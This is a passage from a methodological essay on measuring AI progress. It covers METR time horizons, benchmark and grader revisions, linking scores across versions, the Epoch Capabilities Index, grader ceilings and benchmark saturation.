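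Agents fail at about half of OpenAI's three-hour assignments, while METR's update reportedly puts the best models near 50% success on tasks that take a person a working week. Part of the difference may be that the two organizations time different people. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, three hours of their work could take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, judging by the few short jobs on which METR compared contractors with maintainers. OpenAI's assignments may also be less clearly defined than METR's tasks.

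OpenAI's approach does not hold the tasks constant. Its researchers may give agents harder assignments as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. They may also learn which assignments suit an agent, which would make progress look faster than it is. Outsiders cannot check whether either is happening, or give the same assignments to another company's model.

### The expenditure horizon

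METR has also tried a measure that does not require a person to complete the same task as the AI agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon", which applies to problems where people and agents can keep improving a result. METR compares how much improvement each achieves on a given budget, which covers wages, the cost of running the agent and computing power for experiments. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement, with the agent the better choice on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

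METR estimated the human effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about the hours they had spent, and also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

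Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

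The contest gave METR far more human work than it could easily have commissioned. A 33-fold increase in speed equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, these gains would represent 5,600 hours of work, worth more than $800,000. An agent also earns credit for partial progress on this measure, which it would not on a pass-or-fail task.

But the result still depends on an estimate of human effort, which METR stresses is very uncertain. If an agent quickly achieves a gain of 1.3% and then stops improving, its expenditure horizon is the amount people would need to spend to match that gain. At $2,500 for each 1%, the horizon is $3,250. At $5,000, it is $6,500. The contributors had to estimate their hours from memory, and they spent most of those hours on ideas that failed, which are easy to forget. Omitting forgotten hours would make human work look cheaper than it is and the agents'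 horizons too low.

The agents also started from a record that volunteers had been improving for almost two years. If the average of 16 hours includes earlier, easier steps, people would now need longer to improve the record by another 1%, and the comparison is unfair to the agents. An expenditure horizon of $3,300 on one contest also cannot be placed on METR's existing trend, because it measures the point at which people become cheaper than agents rather than the length of task an agent can complete.

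### What evaluators should publish

Wei and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that evaluators should collect human baselines more rigorously and report them more openly, and they drew up a checklist for this. Their case is stronger for long tasks, because few organizations can afford to repeat the attempts. If an evaluator publishes only an average time, readers can't tell how many people it comes from or how many others gave up.

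Readers would need the length and outcome of every attempt, including the failures, along with each person's experience, pay and time limit. With the failures they could run the survival analysis that METR has not used, and with the experience they could check whether stronger people had timed the harder tasks. If several organizations published such data, they could pool it and share the cost of the long attempts. For tasks without timed attempts, the evaluator can at least publish who estimated the length and how close that person's earlier estimates came to measured times.

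## Changes of tasks, graders and rubrics in the middle of a series

Longer tasks and corrected answer keys improve a test, but scores from before and after such changes are not directly comparable. Joining them in one trend line can bend the line even if the systems' rate of improvement has not changed. Leaving a faulty test unchanged also distorts the trend, because a constant grading error flattens it near the top of the scale. Retesting all the old systems on the repaired test would avoid both problems, but this is often impossible.

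### What a repair requires

The work needed to update old scores depends on what the evaluators changed. If they correct a statistical formula, they can recalculate every old score from the recorded passes and failures. If they correct an answer key or replace a judge model, they can re-mark the old systems' answers, provided they kept them. If they introduce new tasks, reword questions or change the harness, they have to run the old systems again. Companies withdraw old models from service, and outsiders can then rerun only those released for download.

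Changing the grader alone can create a large false gain. On the physics benchmark PHYBench, Ansari and colleagues eliminated a 20-point gap between two models, mainly by replacing the grader. If the benchmark's owners had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with the old grader and GPT-5.6 Sol with the new one, they would have reported a gain of more than 40 points between two systems of about equal ability. Adding a constant to the old scores would not have fixed this, because the change raised one model's score by about 20 points more than the other's.

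### METR's January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0, its original suite of 170 tasks, with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. Of the 53 changed tasks, 26 got a new figure for how long they take a human. The other 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, stayed the same. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

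METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR also skipped models that were far behind the best ones when released, since they would hardly affect the trend. It had run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew them.

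These are the seven models for which METR's comparison gives both an old and a new time horizon:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
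| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All the new estimates except the one for the later GPT-4 lie within the old confidence intervals. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the intervals describe how much an estimate would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so chance alone should have moved the estimates less than that.

The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of weaker models and raised those of stronger ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so horizons appeared to grow about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, although no model had changed. A post titled *metr time horizons now 10x year* calls the faster estimate the most relevant news in the revision. But much of the added speed comes from the lower estimates for GPT-4. Between its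 March 2023 version and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one, and about four fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4's lower starting point.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it has no rigid rule for choosing them. It accepts a slight change in what the time horizon measures in exchange for a better suite. The new suite shortened the estimated post-2023 doubling time by 21%, a larger change than ErnestScribbler got from any way of handling errors in the human times.

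The trend from 2019 to 2025 hardly changed. METR stitched together the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new ones for later models, and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. However, stitching shrank the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If GPT-3.5's horizon was about 30 seconds, the figure Lee gives, that step was 3.4 doublings with GPT-4's old estimate but only 2.8 with its new one. Apparently slower progress before GPT-4 offsets the faster progress after it. METR notes that the stitched trend is slightly less straight than the old one.

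### New tasks and new software

Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, it had to check which of them had moved the estimates. It ran three models on all four combinations of tasks and software, with these time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
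| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same throughout. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference. METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation between runs explain most of the changes. The table supports this for o3, whose horizon rose with the new tasks under either program. For GPT-4o, changing either the tasks or the software alone cut the horizon by about a third.

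### A correction that needed no new runs

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve for each model. Instead of looking only for the best fit to the model's results, the program maximised

***C* × (fit to the results) − *β*²**

where *β* is the slope of the curve and *C* was 10. Subtracting *β*² is a form of regularization, a standard way to stop a program from choosing extreme values when data are scarce. Here it penalised steep curves, so all the fitted curves came out slightly too flat. METR removed the effect by raising *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

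Like noise in the task lengths, the mistake made strong models' 50% horizons too long. A flatter curve also makes the horizon too short for weak models, which fail most tasks. Both errors make the trend too steep. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

At 89 days per doubling, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. METR's January doubling times predate the correction, but the effect on them should be small. If the correction lowered the estimate for the latest model in a two-year trend by the full 20% and left the earliest unchanged, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider than the correction.

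METR made this repair without access to the old models by refitting the curves to results it already had. Its public page keeps both the original and the current series, with a dated list of changes, so someone who copied down a horizon in February can find out why the figure was different in March.

### FrontierMath's corrected set

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and the hardest are in a section called Tier 4. In June 2026 its owner, Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on the original Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026.

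These two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the difference. Suppose 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were also faulty and no system could get credit for them. The highest possible score was then 58%, so a system that scored 5% had solved about 9% of the sound problems. It would probably have scored about 9% on a fully repaired set. Even if it had solved all the faulty problems after Epoch repaired them, it would have scored only about 47%, half of what GPT-6 Astra later achieved.

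The corrected set makes much more difference for the highest-scoring models. Under the same assumptions, GPT-6 Astra would have reached only 58% on the original problems, which would have looked like a plateau well short of mastery.

### ARC-AGI-3's references and harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, released it in March 2026 with a paper in which the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision, rescoring put another company's model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the lead with 0.50%.

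Scores on this test depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so the human counts are part of the grader. In a simplified version where the score is the human count divided by the system's count, a system that took 400 actions on a puzzle that takes people 20 would score 5%. If the evaluators decided that 30 was a fairer human count, the system's score would rise to 7.5% without another run. Measuring a trend in these scores therefore requires the same human counts throughout, just as measuring a trend in time horizons requires consistent task lengths.

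The harness made a much larger difference in September, when ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. In July, ARC Prize had given Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16%. Comparing that score with the 99.9% result shows a gain of about 70 points in six weeks, while comparing it with the standard-harness result shows a gain of about 33.

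ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the like-for-like one. The higher figure may be a better guide to what customers can do with the model, since they can use those features too. But it belongs on a trend line only with scores from other models that were also tested in harnesses suited to them.

### Indices and company data with several versions

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and revises the mix from time to time. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, which the firm introduced in September 2026. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that by late November, OpenAI was quoting version 5.0.1 for its new GPT-6.2 models. It adds that the leading models were tied at 62 on the firm's ranking, unless one counts Claude Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting.

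If the 62 comes from the newest version, a reader who compares it with 61 will conclude that the best models barely improved in the autumn, and one who compares it with 53 will conclude that they gained nine points. Neither comparison is valid, because measuring the gain requires running a September model and a November model on the same version.

Companies' internal data have the same problem. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its agents complete its researchers' assignments. In November, it released a longer series with what Naam calls "an updated methodology". The two releases should overlap for several months. If their success rates for those months are about the same, readers can join the two series with some confidence. If not, the difference shows roughly how much of any later gain came from the change of method.

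### How to link two versions

When evaluators cannot retest every old system, they can retest some of them and convert the scores of the rest. Testing specialists call this linking:

1. Run a group of common systems on both versions. The group should range from weak to strong, and the harness should stay the same.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a system's new score from its old one. Horizons suit a logarithmic scale, and percentages suit the logarithm of the odds.
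3. Use the curve to convert the scores of systems that took only the old version. The conversion is trustworthy only for systems about as capable as those in the common group.
4. Add the uncertainty of the conversion to the uncertainty of the original score.

The seven models in METR's comparison can serve as the common group, although their harness did not stay exactly the same. The simplest way to link the old and new series is to multiply every old horizon by a single conversion factor. The geometric mean of the seven changes is 0.96, so this method would lower every old horizon by 4%. The change is small because the falls for GPT-4 roughly cancel the rises for later models. A single factor also cannot change the doubling time, because it moves every point on a logarithmic chart by the same distance.

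A straight line on logarithmic scales does better. Fitted to the seven models, with horizons in minutes, it gives

**new horizon ≈ 0.35 × (old horizon)^1.26**

The exponent is above 1, so the line lowers short horizons and raises long ones. The next table compares the two links with METR's measurements, in minutes. The fit excludes GPT-4o, so GPT-4o is an independent test.

| Model | Old suite | One factor | Fitted line | Measured on new suite |
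|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 5 |
| o3 | 94 | 90 | 106 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 133 | 173 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 278 | 438 | 320 |

The line predicts GPT-4o well and is more accurate than the single factor for every model here except Claude Opus 4.5, which it overestimates by more than a third. It also reproduces the change in the trend. An exponent of 1.26 increases every distance on the logarithmic scale by 26%, which shortens a doubling time of 165 days to 131, the figure METR measured. The match is this close partly by luck, because METR's two trends use slightly different sets of models.

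Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, which may explain why GPT-4's horizon moved so much. The horizon lies in that range, so its falls of 35% and 57% may correspond to only a small change in estimated ability. If so, a straight line relating task length to difficulty is also only an approximation, and a better model would allow for difficulty staying nearly flat across that range.

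### The error in a linked score

METR's comparison gives no estimate for Grok 4 on the new suite. Its horizon on the old suite was 109 minutes, which the fitted line converts to about 128 minutes. Based on the seven models' scatter around the line, the conversion alone has a 95% margin of error of about a factor of two in either direction.

The original estimate was also uncertain, with an interval of 48 to 235 minutes. If the two errors are independent, Grok 4's horizon on the new suite could be from about 37 minutes to more than 7 hours. METR's direct measurement of o3 on the new suite has an interval of only 74 to 201 minutes. A linked score can fill a gap in a long trend, but it is too imprecise to rank two models of similar strength.

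Converting scores outside the range of the common systems is riskier. If the line also held for the three models before GPT-4, the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 would be about 155 days, instead of the 196 days in METR's stitched trend, which uses those models' old estimates unconverted. None of the seven models is weaker than GPT-4, so they can't be used to test whether the old estimates needed conversion, but METR's assumption that they didn't is more plausible for the weakest models. The line would give GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than any task in the suite. Also, METR added only HCAST tasks, and nearly all of these are far too long for GPT-2, whose horizon depends mainly on tasks that take a few seconds.

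Extrapolation at the top of the scale has a larger effect on current debates. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Todd converted results from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index into task length. Any such conversion relies on models that have both an index score and a measured time horizon. But METR calls measurements above 16 hours on its January suite unreliable, so that suite can't provide reliable data for the conversion at 30 to 40 hours.

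METR's November 2026 update, with its much longer tasks, could supply such points, but it also adds another break to the series. An old model that fails every week-long task is little help in relating the new scale to the old one, and so is a new model that passes every short task. Only models that pass some tasks and fail others on both versions are useful for linking the scales, and most of those are recent. METR would probably have to convert a model's score twice to place it on the newest scale if it was tested only on the 2025 suite. If each conversion can be wrong by a factor of about two, as in the Grok 4 example, the two together can be wrong by a factor of almost three.

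## Gradable tasks and the indices built from them

Linking can join different benchmarks as well as two versions of one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks to track progress over many years, although most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. But an index can include only tasks that someone has made into a benchmark, and most of those are gradable tasks, meaning that a program can easily and reliably check whether the AI succeeded. If AI systems improve faster on such tasks than on other work, the index overstates general progress even if every task is graded correctly.

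### How the selection works

METR and most other benchmark makers keep costs down by using tasks that a program can score. METR makes roughly 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. If an expert needed an hour to judge each run, judging one model would take 25 working weeks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR's July 2025 comparison of benchmarks, describes benchmark tasks as "nearly always cheap to run and score".

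Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take and reduces the need for value judgements. The tasks also involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom punish mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goals may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

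Developers then train their models on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts, so every attempt must be graded. A program can grade millions of attempts at programming problems at little cost. But when a model proposes a new research direction, it may take months to find out whether the idea was good. Newsroom America cites proposing research directions as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

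Finally, an index combines existing benchmarks. Suppose a program can check 30% of the tasks in some job but 90% of the tasks in an index. AI systems succeed on 60% of the checkable tasks and 30% of the others, so their success rate is 39% on the job and 57% on the index. If they gain 20 percentage points on the checkable tasks and 5 on the others over the next year, their success rate rises by 9.5 points on the job and 18.5 on the index.

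If they had gained 5 points on both kinds of task, the index would still have been 18 points too high but would have shown the right gain. A skewed sample distorts only the level unless the two kinds of task improve at different rates, in which case it also distorts the trend. Training on gradable tasks is a reason to expect different rates. METR says it does not know whether real tasks differ from benchmarks by a constant factor or in their rate of improvement. It also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon.

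### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

**score = σ(α(C − D))**

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's time-horizon formula, *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When *C* and *D* are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope *α* determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. On a benchmark with *D* = 2 and *α* = 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 (estimated capability 1.60) and 88% for GPT-5 (estimated capability 2.65).

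A program fits *C*, *D* and *α* to the known scores by minimising the squared errors. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if scores from other models link their benchmarks.

The scores do not fully determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index uses a more readable scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives its anchor points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

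Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Using their values for the two anchor models, this is about 13 to 16 points a year on the public scale, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. They also found a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon, in minutes:

**time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)**

For GPT-5 this gives a horizon of about three hours. The formula was fitted to around 60% of the models in METR's data and tested on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (*R*² = 0.85).

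The index covers more fields than METR's tasks do, but Ho and colleagues say their selection is probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Their examples include FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified, and GeoBench, in which a model has to identify where a photograph was taken. All five are graded with an answer key or a program.

A field's influence on the index also depends on how many benchmarks it has. The method uses one overall score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, as Ho and colleagues point out. If researchers published ten new mathematics benchmarks and one on managing a team, mathematics would count for much more than management, regardless of its importance in real work. Users can choose the benchmarks or their weights, but they can't give weight to a skill that no benchmark measures.

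### Grader ceilings in the index

The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model scores 100%. Suppose that going from 50% to 90% on a benchmark corresponds to 10 index points, and that the grader accepts 93% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The table shows where the formula would place four systems given only their scores on this benchmark and its true difficulty and slope. Capabilities are in index points above the benchmark's difficulty.

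| True success rate | True capability | Observed score | Capability inferred from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 47.5% | −0.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 83.9% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 20.9 | 92.1% | 11.2 |
| 99.9% | 31.4 | 92.9% | 11.7 |

The last system is more than 10 points better than the one before it but appears only half a point better. A perfect system could not score above 11.8.

Harder benchmarks can prevent most of this error. Suppose the system with 99% true success scores 50% on a harder benchmark that has the same slope and an accurate grader. At the system's true capability, the formula predicts 99% on the old benchmark, where the observed score is 92.1%. The curve is so flat near the top that lowering the capability estimate slightly would hardly improve the fit to the old score, but would quickly worsen the fit to the harder benchmark's score. The best capability estimate is therefore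 only about 0.05 points too low.

This assumes both curves are known, but the program has to estimate them from the same scores. It may fit a flatter curve to the old benchmark to allow for the plateau. If that curve passes through the observed scores of the 50% and 99% systems, the step from 50% to 90% looks like 14.3 points instead of 10, and the step from 90% to 99% looks like 6.6 instead of 10.9, so steady progress would look like a slowdown. Harder benchmarks also stop helping once the best models approach the top of them, as GPT-6 Astra has on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath.

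Ho and colleagues acknowledge that faulty questions can keep scores below 100% and that guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options. Their main formula corrects for neither, although they relax the shape of the curve in a robustness check. Guessing also affects WinoGrande, the benchmark that sets the zero of their scale. Its questions have two options, so a system that guesses scores about 50%, which is the score the formula assigns to a system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

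Epoch AI does make both corrections in a smaller index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems:

**corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)**

If the result is negative, Epoch AI sets it to zero. The calculation solves the score relation for the true success rate, with the guessing rate as *f* and the ceiling as *s*. Doing the same for the Epoch Capabilities Index would require a ceiling for every benchmark, and few have had an audit that could establish one.

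### Progress in different fields

In July 2025, METR compared how fast AI was progressing in different fields, using nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. Where only a model's overall score was public, METR assumed the typical slope from its own suite (*β* = 0.6) and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that require operating websites or desktop software, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind. METR was very uncertain about OSWorld, the benchmark for desktop software, because METR had only overall scores for it.

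A program checks the computer-use tasks too, so the gap does not show what happens when grading is hard. Some of the gap may come from poor tools, since OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The only series not drawn from a benchmark, the one for Tesla's self-driving software, improved most slowly, doubling about every 20 months. This is consistent with benchmarks favouring fast-moving fields, but driving differs from programming in many other ways.

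The comparison also left out most kinds of work. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that their key skills are mostly missing from these benchmarks. The price of work is also not a reliable guide to how hard it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with what a job paid.

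Later evidence suggests that training can speed up some fields more than others. Ho and colleagues found that their index began to rise 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, but their detection method gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so this result alone is weak evidence. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI warns that these three measures focus on programming and mathematics, which are easy to check automatically, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

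The fourth measure, the WeirdML index, showed no acceleration. A program grades WeirdML too, so gradability alone was apparently not enough to produce acceleration. Epoch AI suggests the reason may be that models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the trend depends on what developers train for, and gradability matters because it makes training easier. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

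Developers' priorities also show up as differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for programming and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

### Messier tasks

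In a 2025 paper first released as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar effect within METR's own suite. They rated the longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the environment changes during the task. AI agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but they improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half.

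This suggests that messiness lowers the level of performance without changing the trend, at least within the range tested. No task had more than 8 of the 16 properties, and a program could score every task. Writing a good research paper, for example, would be considerably messier. Developers can also train on moderately messy tasks if a program can check them, so similar progress on both halves provides little evidence about work that no program can grade.

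### Tasks that require judgement

METR has recently begun to test such work more directly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days to find out how much it might speed up AI research. One task was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which can be graded by timing it. Another tested how well the model could reason about a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

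According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found that Claude Opus 5.5 improved moderately on Claude Fable 5.1, with no sudden leap. On long tasks, METR saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These conclusions combine all the tasks, so they do not show whether judgement improved more slowly than other abilities. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

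The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November added two tasks that depend on judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations, was not surprised by the results and thought much more work was necessary.

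The result on evaluation design shows that current models are weak at designing evaluations by METR's standards, but it can't show how fast they are improving. A model could get much better and still never produce a design the researchers consider useful. If the researchers had rejected 20 out of 20 designs, for example, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14%. Readers would also need to know how often the same researchers approve designs by people. When METR asked software maintainers to judge code, the maintainers rejected about a third of the human contributions their own projects had once accepted.

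Errors in human judgement can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the true success rate rises from 40% to 80% on both programming tasks and judgement tasks. A grading program that accepts 98% of correct programming solutions and 2% of wrong ones would measure a gain of about 38 points. Human graders who accept 70% of good judgements and 30% of bad ones would measure a gain of 16 points. Someone who compared the two trends would conclude that judgement was improving less than half as fast as programming.

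Random errors of this kind in the reference ratings would not explain why people did better than models on the philosophical arguments, because they would lower the scores of both and narrow the gap. A shared bias could widen the gap, for instance if the raters and the human participants had similar training and tended to favour the same kinds of argument. METR could test for this by having people from a different philosophical tradition rate some of the arguments.

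### Can one number represent other work?

Defenders of composite indices can reply that AI systems' abilities rise together. Ho and colleagues' single capability number explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They also cite an Epoch AI analysis in which two components explain most of the variation between models. The first is close to general capability, and the second separates out models good at programming but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models. If one general ability accounts for so much of the variation across tests, it may also predict performance on work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

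GDPval offers some support for this. Its outputs are compared by professionals rather than programs, and its scores have also risen quickly, so rapid progress is evidently not limited to tasks with an answer key. But GDPval's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and some of the gain could come from better formatting.

A strong correlation does not mean that two abilities grow at the same rate. If judgement always improved a quarter as fast as programming, the two would be perfectly correlated. Most newer models are better at nearly everything, so comparing models from different years will produce high correlations between almost any two skills. The correlations also come from benchmarks, so they mostly measure how well one gradable task predicts another.

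Even that prediction sometimes fails within a single field. SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizons both measure software work, but predicting the horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores was less accurate than using the average horizon for every model, with a negative *R*² on the models that Ho and colleagues held back for testing. They had few models with both scores, so this may be chance. The index as a whole predicted horizons much better.

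Naam compares the index with work inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on research assignments of about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Google's succeed at the same rate on tasks of about nine minutes. Horizons estimated from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam blames the gap partly on automatic grading, which he says steers benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks.

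Part of the gap arises because the measures use different people's times. If company researchers have the same advantage over newcomers as METR's maintainers had on a few short jobs, adjusting for it still leaves a gap of about two to eight times. Naam's finding that the gap is growing would be stronger evidence against the index, because a constant gap would not change the trend. But the gap may also be growing because the assignments are getting harder.

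A fairer test would use the same set of judgement tasks for models from before and after the 2024 acceleration. The same experts would grade all the work without knowing which model produced it, and researchers would compare the grades with the index. If a ten-point gain in the index came with as much improvement in judgement after 2024 as before, the index would be a reasonable guide to such work, even if judgement started from a lower level. If it came with much less, the claim that one number tracks ungraded work would be wrong for the period that matters most to current forecasts.

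The experts' mistakes would not invalidate this test as long as their error rates were the same for old and new models, because the mistakes would then shrink the measured gains in both periods by the same proportion. The tasks would have to be hard enough that no model came close to a perfect score, and easy enough that the older models sometimes succeeded. A test that every model fails, like METR's evaluation design task, could not settle the question.

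## Telling a grader's ceiling from a limit of capability

To find out whether a plateau comes from the systems or the grader, researchers have to examine individual questions and answers, regrade the answers, or give the systems new questions.

### What the saturation index measures

Akhtar and colleagues, who presented their study of saturation at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, use an index that compares the gap between the highest score, *s*₁, and the fifth highest, *s*₅, with the random error in that gap:

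**SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*)**

**index = e^(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)**

Here *n* is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at an index of 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so the index is 0.92.

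Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, while the usual formula for the standard error divides by *n*. They chose the square root because the largest benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise almost never count as saturated. With the usual formula, the error on MATH-500 would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which is low. When they applied that formula to all the benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five. Their finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation therefore depends heavily on this choice.

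They also found that the most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but part of this result follows from the formula. If a benchmark had four times as many questions and the same scores, an index of 0.92 would fall to 0.84.

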